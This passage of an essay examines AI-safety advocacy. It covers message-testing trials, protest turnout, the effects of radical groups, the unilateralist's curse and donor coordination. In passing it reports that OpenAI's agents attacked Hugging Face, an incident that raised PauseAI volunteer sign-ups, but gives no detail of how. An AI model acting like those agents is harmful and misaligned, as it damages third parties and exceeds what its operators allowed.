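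*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants safety groups to change their message, reports scores for different arguments on an index of willingness to act. The environment scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which argument led people to sign.

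If each participant read one argument, only about 300 people saw each. That is enough to detect a large gap between the top and bottom arguments, but probably not to rank those that finished close together. The trial also covered only Britain. The Lab had planned an American experiment too, and warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, that messages which work in a survey might fail in a real campaign. The environmental argument came first, and the proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors, so the Lab may have had a reason to prefer that result. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits how far any preference could have shaped the result.

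An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found existential risk the weakest, but its strongest messages were about jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find rapid change hard to imagine, and see no role for themselves in a story where everyone dies.

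The Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It did not assign people to be angry, so those who were already inclined to act may have become angrier as they read. By contrast, *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action*, a study of 31,324 American adults, found that anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety and hope all predicted engagement. The most effective messages produced both good and bad feelings.

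Turnout at protests seems to fit the trial. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Meanwhile, a petition against a single data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures, and Seattle's council received more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. Waging Nonviolence (2026) cites an estimate that local opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion of data center projects in 2025.

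But signing a petition takes far less time than marching, so the number of signatures and the number of marchers measure different things. The data center campaigners also lived near the site and had a local council decision they could try to influence. Londoners who fear extinction have no similar decision to target, which may explain the low turnout better than the message does.

Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled over the summer to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His warning was about extinction, the subject that did worst in the trial. It may have worked because he had just given up his job, or because so many people saw it that 681 was a tiny share of them. ControlAI's success with British parliamentarians is another reason not to drop the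 subject altogether.

Talk of extinction also doesn't seem to make people forget other harms. The founder's essay describes experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which Hoes and Gilardi found that such talk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems.

Time with other people may matter more than a well-chosen argument. In 2026 a British climate campaign organised local screenings of a 50-minute film, most followed by a discussion. CAST's *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people surveyed within 80 minutes of the start intended to contact a politician, compared with 74 per cent of those surveyed after more than two hours. Each extra screening in a constituency was associated with 17 per cent higher odds of its MP signing the campaign's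 statement in any given week. But the keenest people probably stayed longest, and places with energetic organisers would have had more screenings and more lobbying anyway.

### Do large protests change policy?

Large protests often happen where opinion is already changing, so a law passed after a protest might have passed anyway. Andreas Madestam and three other economists used the weather to separate the effect of protests from the effect of changing opinion. They studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. They compared places where rain kept people away with places where rain had been just as likely but the day stayed dry.

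Where the weather was good for the rallies, the local movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester was associated with well over one extra Republican vote, so the rallies must have affected people who weren't there. Members of Congress whose districts had larger rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards. This is an exception to Lee and colleagues' finding that legislators seldom change position because of their voters.

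The Tea Party rallies took place in hundreds of towns at once, with a friendly party and television network ready to help. They gave local activists a chance to meet and plan the next campaign. A single march in Washington might not do that for AI safety, even with the same number of people. Rain falls on whole regions, so there were also fewer independent comparisons than counties.

### Radical groups and moderate ones

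A group that blocks roads or disrupts meetings can make its moderate allies look reasonable or damage their reputation. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights and climate movements. When the radical group used extreme tactics, readers supported the moderate group more because it seemed less radical by comparison. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

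The participants could see clearly that the two groups were separate, but few members of the public could say how Stop AI differs from PauseAI, and opponents have good reason to blur the distinction. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Radikaler Protest ist oft zu radikal* describes another experiment, in which invented social media posts about radical climate protests put people off the cause itself. Angry comments under the posts had the same effect.

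Insulate Britain's members blocked motorways. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the public disliked the group's tactics, but that Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a much bigger issue and so helping more moderate groups get policy changes.

Some AI protesters have also begun to take direct action. Pull The Plug, a British group with about 300 members, interrupts industry dinners and posts the videos online. A speech that one member shouted from a chair at a London conference received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Getting this attention takes little effort, and there is little evidence from the experiments that interrupting a dinner does much damage.

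Violence can turn people against a movement. Omar Wasow studied American protests of the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, probably by enough to elect Richard Nixon in 1968. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. But neither group can control everyone who shares its fears, and a movement that tells people AI may soon kill everyone has more reason than most to watch for members who conclude that anything is justified.

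### When groups that agree get in each other's way

Even without radicals, groups with the same goal can waste each other's efforts. Green-Lowe estimated that a typical congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If three safety groups each ask for half an hour to explain the same risk, the aide may have time for only one of them. The Center's former employee thought this worry was exaggerated. Representative Bill Foster attended the Center's demonstration of AI risks and later went to other groups' events, so one meeting can also make a policymaker more interested in attending others.

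Contradictory demands are a more serious problem. An aide might hear from one group that Congress should license AI developers, from another that it should require safety reports, and from PauseAI's American branch that it should seek a treaty banning artificial general intelligence. She may conclude that the experts can't agree, or choose the easiest request and do nothing more. A wide range of demands can also help if the proposed ban makes licensing look moderate, but Simpson and colleagues found no such benefit from extreme demands.

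The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a third problem in 2016, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning groups are each considering a stunt that would harm the cause, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it a good idea. The stunt happens if even one group goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group. If only one group can act, the chance of the stunt happening is 16 per cent. If any of five can, and they judge independently, the chance is 58 per cent, and with ten groups it is 82 per cent.

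Hostile advertising, a badly drafted ballot measure and a leak to a journalist all fit this pattern, because one group can act alone and the others share the consequences. Leicht's complaint about the advertisements against Lori Trahan is partly about this problem. The group that ran them thought they would help, and every safety group that later wanted her trust had to deal with the consequences.

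Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that a group in this position should ask why the others haven't acted, and give some weight to their judgement. But if the stunt would have helped, deferring to the cautious majority loses that benefit, and a movement that waits for everyone's approval will rarely try anything new. Deferring makes most sense when an action is hard to undo and other groups would suffer the consequences, and it is unnecessary for something like a bake sale.

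### Remedies

Donors could start by sharing research, which would take little effort. Judging an advocacy group takes weeks, partly because much of its work is private, and every donor who does it alone repeats the others' effort. The Center's former employee offered to put anyone giving at least $100,000 in touch with an adviser, and proposed an informal group where smaller donors could share recommendations. Such a group would also get donors talking to one another, so they would be less likely to misread each other. But if everyone follows the same adviser, a single mistake by that adviser can force a good organisation to close, so a few independent opinions would be better than one.

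Matching funds give people a reason to donate now. Dean Karlan and John List sent letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal American non-profit. Offering to match gifts raised donations per letter by 19 per cent, not counting the match, and tripling each gift worked no better than doubling it. In a similar test by Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul, a German opera house's charity did better by simply announcing that somebody had already made a large gift than by offering a match. Many matches are a little misleading, because the large donor would have given the money anyway. A donor who releases $500,000 only if 500 other people contribute, and actually keeps it if they don't, is offering something closer to an assurance contract. The organisers then also learn whether their cause has 500 supporters.

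The timing of funding also matters. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* argues that foundations usually join a movement last, because they fund established organisations and a new movement may have little more than a chat group and a church hall. The Climate Emergency Fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups working on data centers and AI, some of which did not yet have names. In Granovetter's terms, it is funding the people with the lowest thresholds. Some of the money will probably be wasted, since most new groups fade, but a small early grant costs much less than trying to build the movement later if it fails to form.

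Groups can divide the work. By 2025 the Secure AI Project was concentrating on state bills, Americans for Responsible Innovation had the largest team in Washington, and PauseAI US ran more than 15 local branches that helped people contact their representatives. This reduces duplication, but somebody still needs to notice the gaps. After the Center closed, its former employee could find no other group drafting a full licensing law, the kind of job that each group may assume another is doing.

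Regular meetings would help with most of these problems. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that groups worried about different harms might find a common aim if they met often. They would struggle to agree on one, for the same reasons that advocates disagree about whether to broaden the movement. But they could still tell one another which offices they plan to visit, what they will ask for, and what they are about to publish. A monthly call would take very little time or money, and a group about to attack a legislator could learn from the others that she is the only legislator returning their calls.
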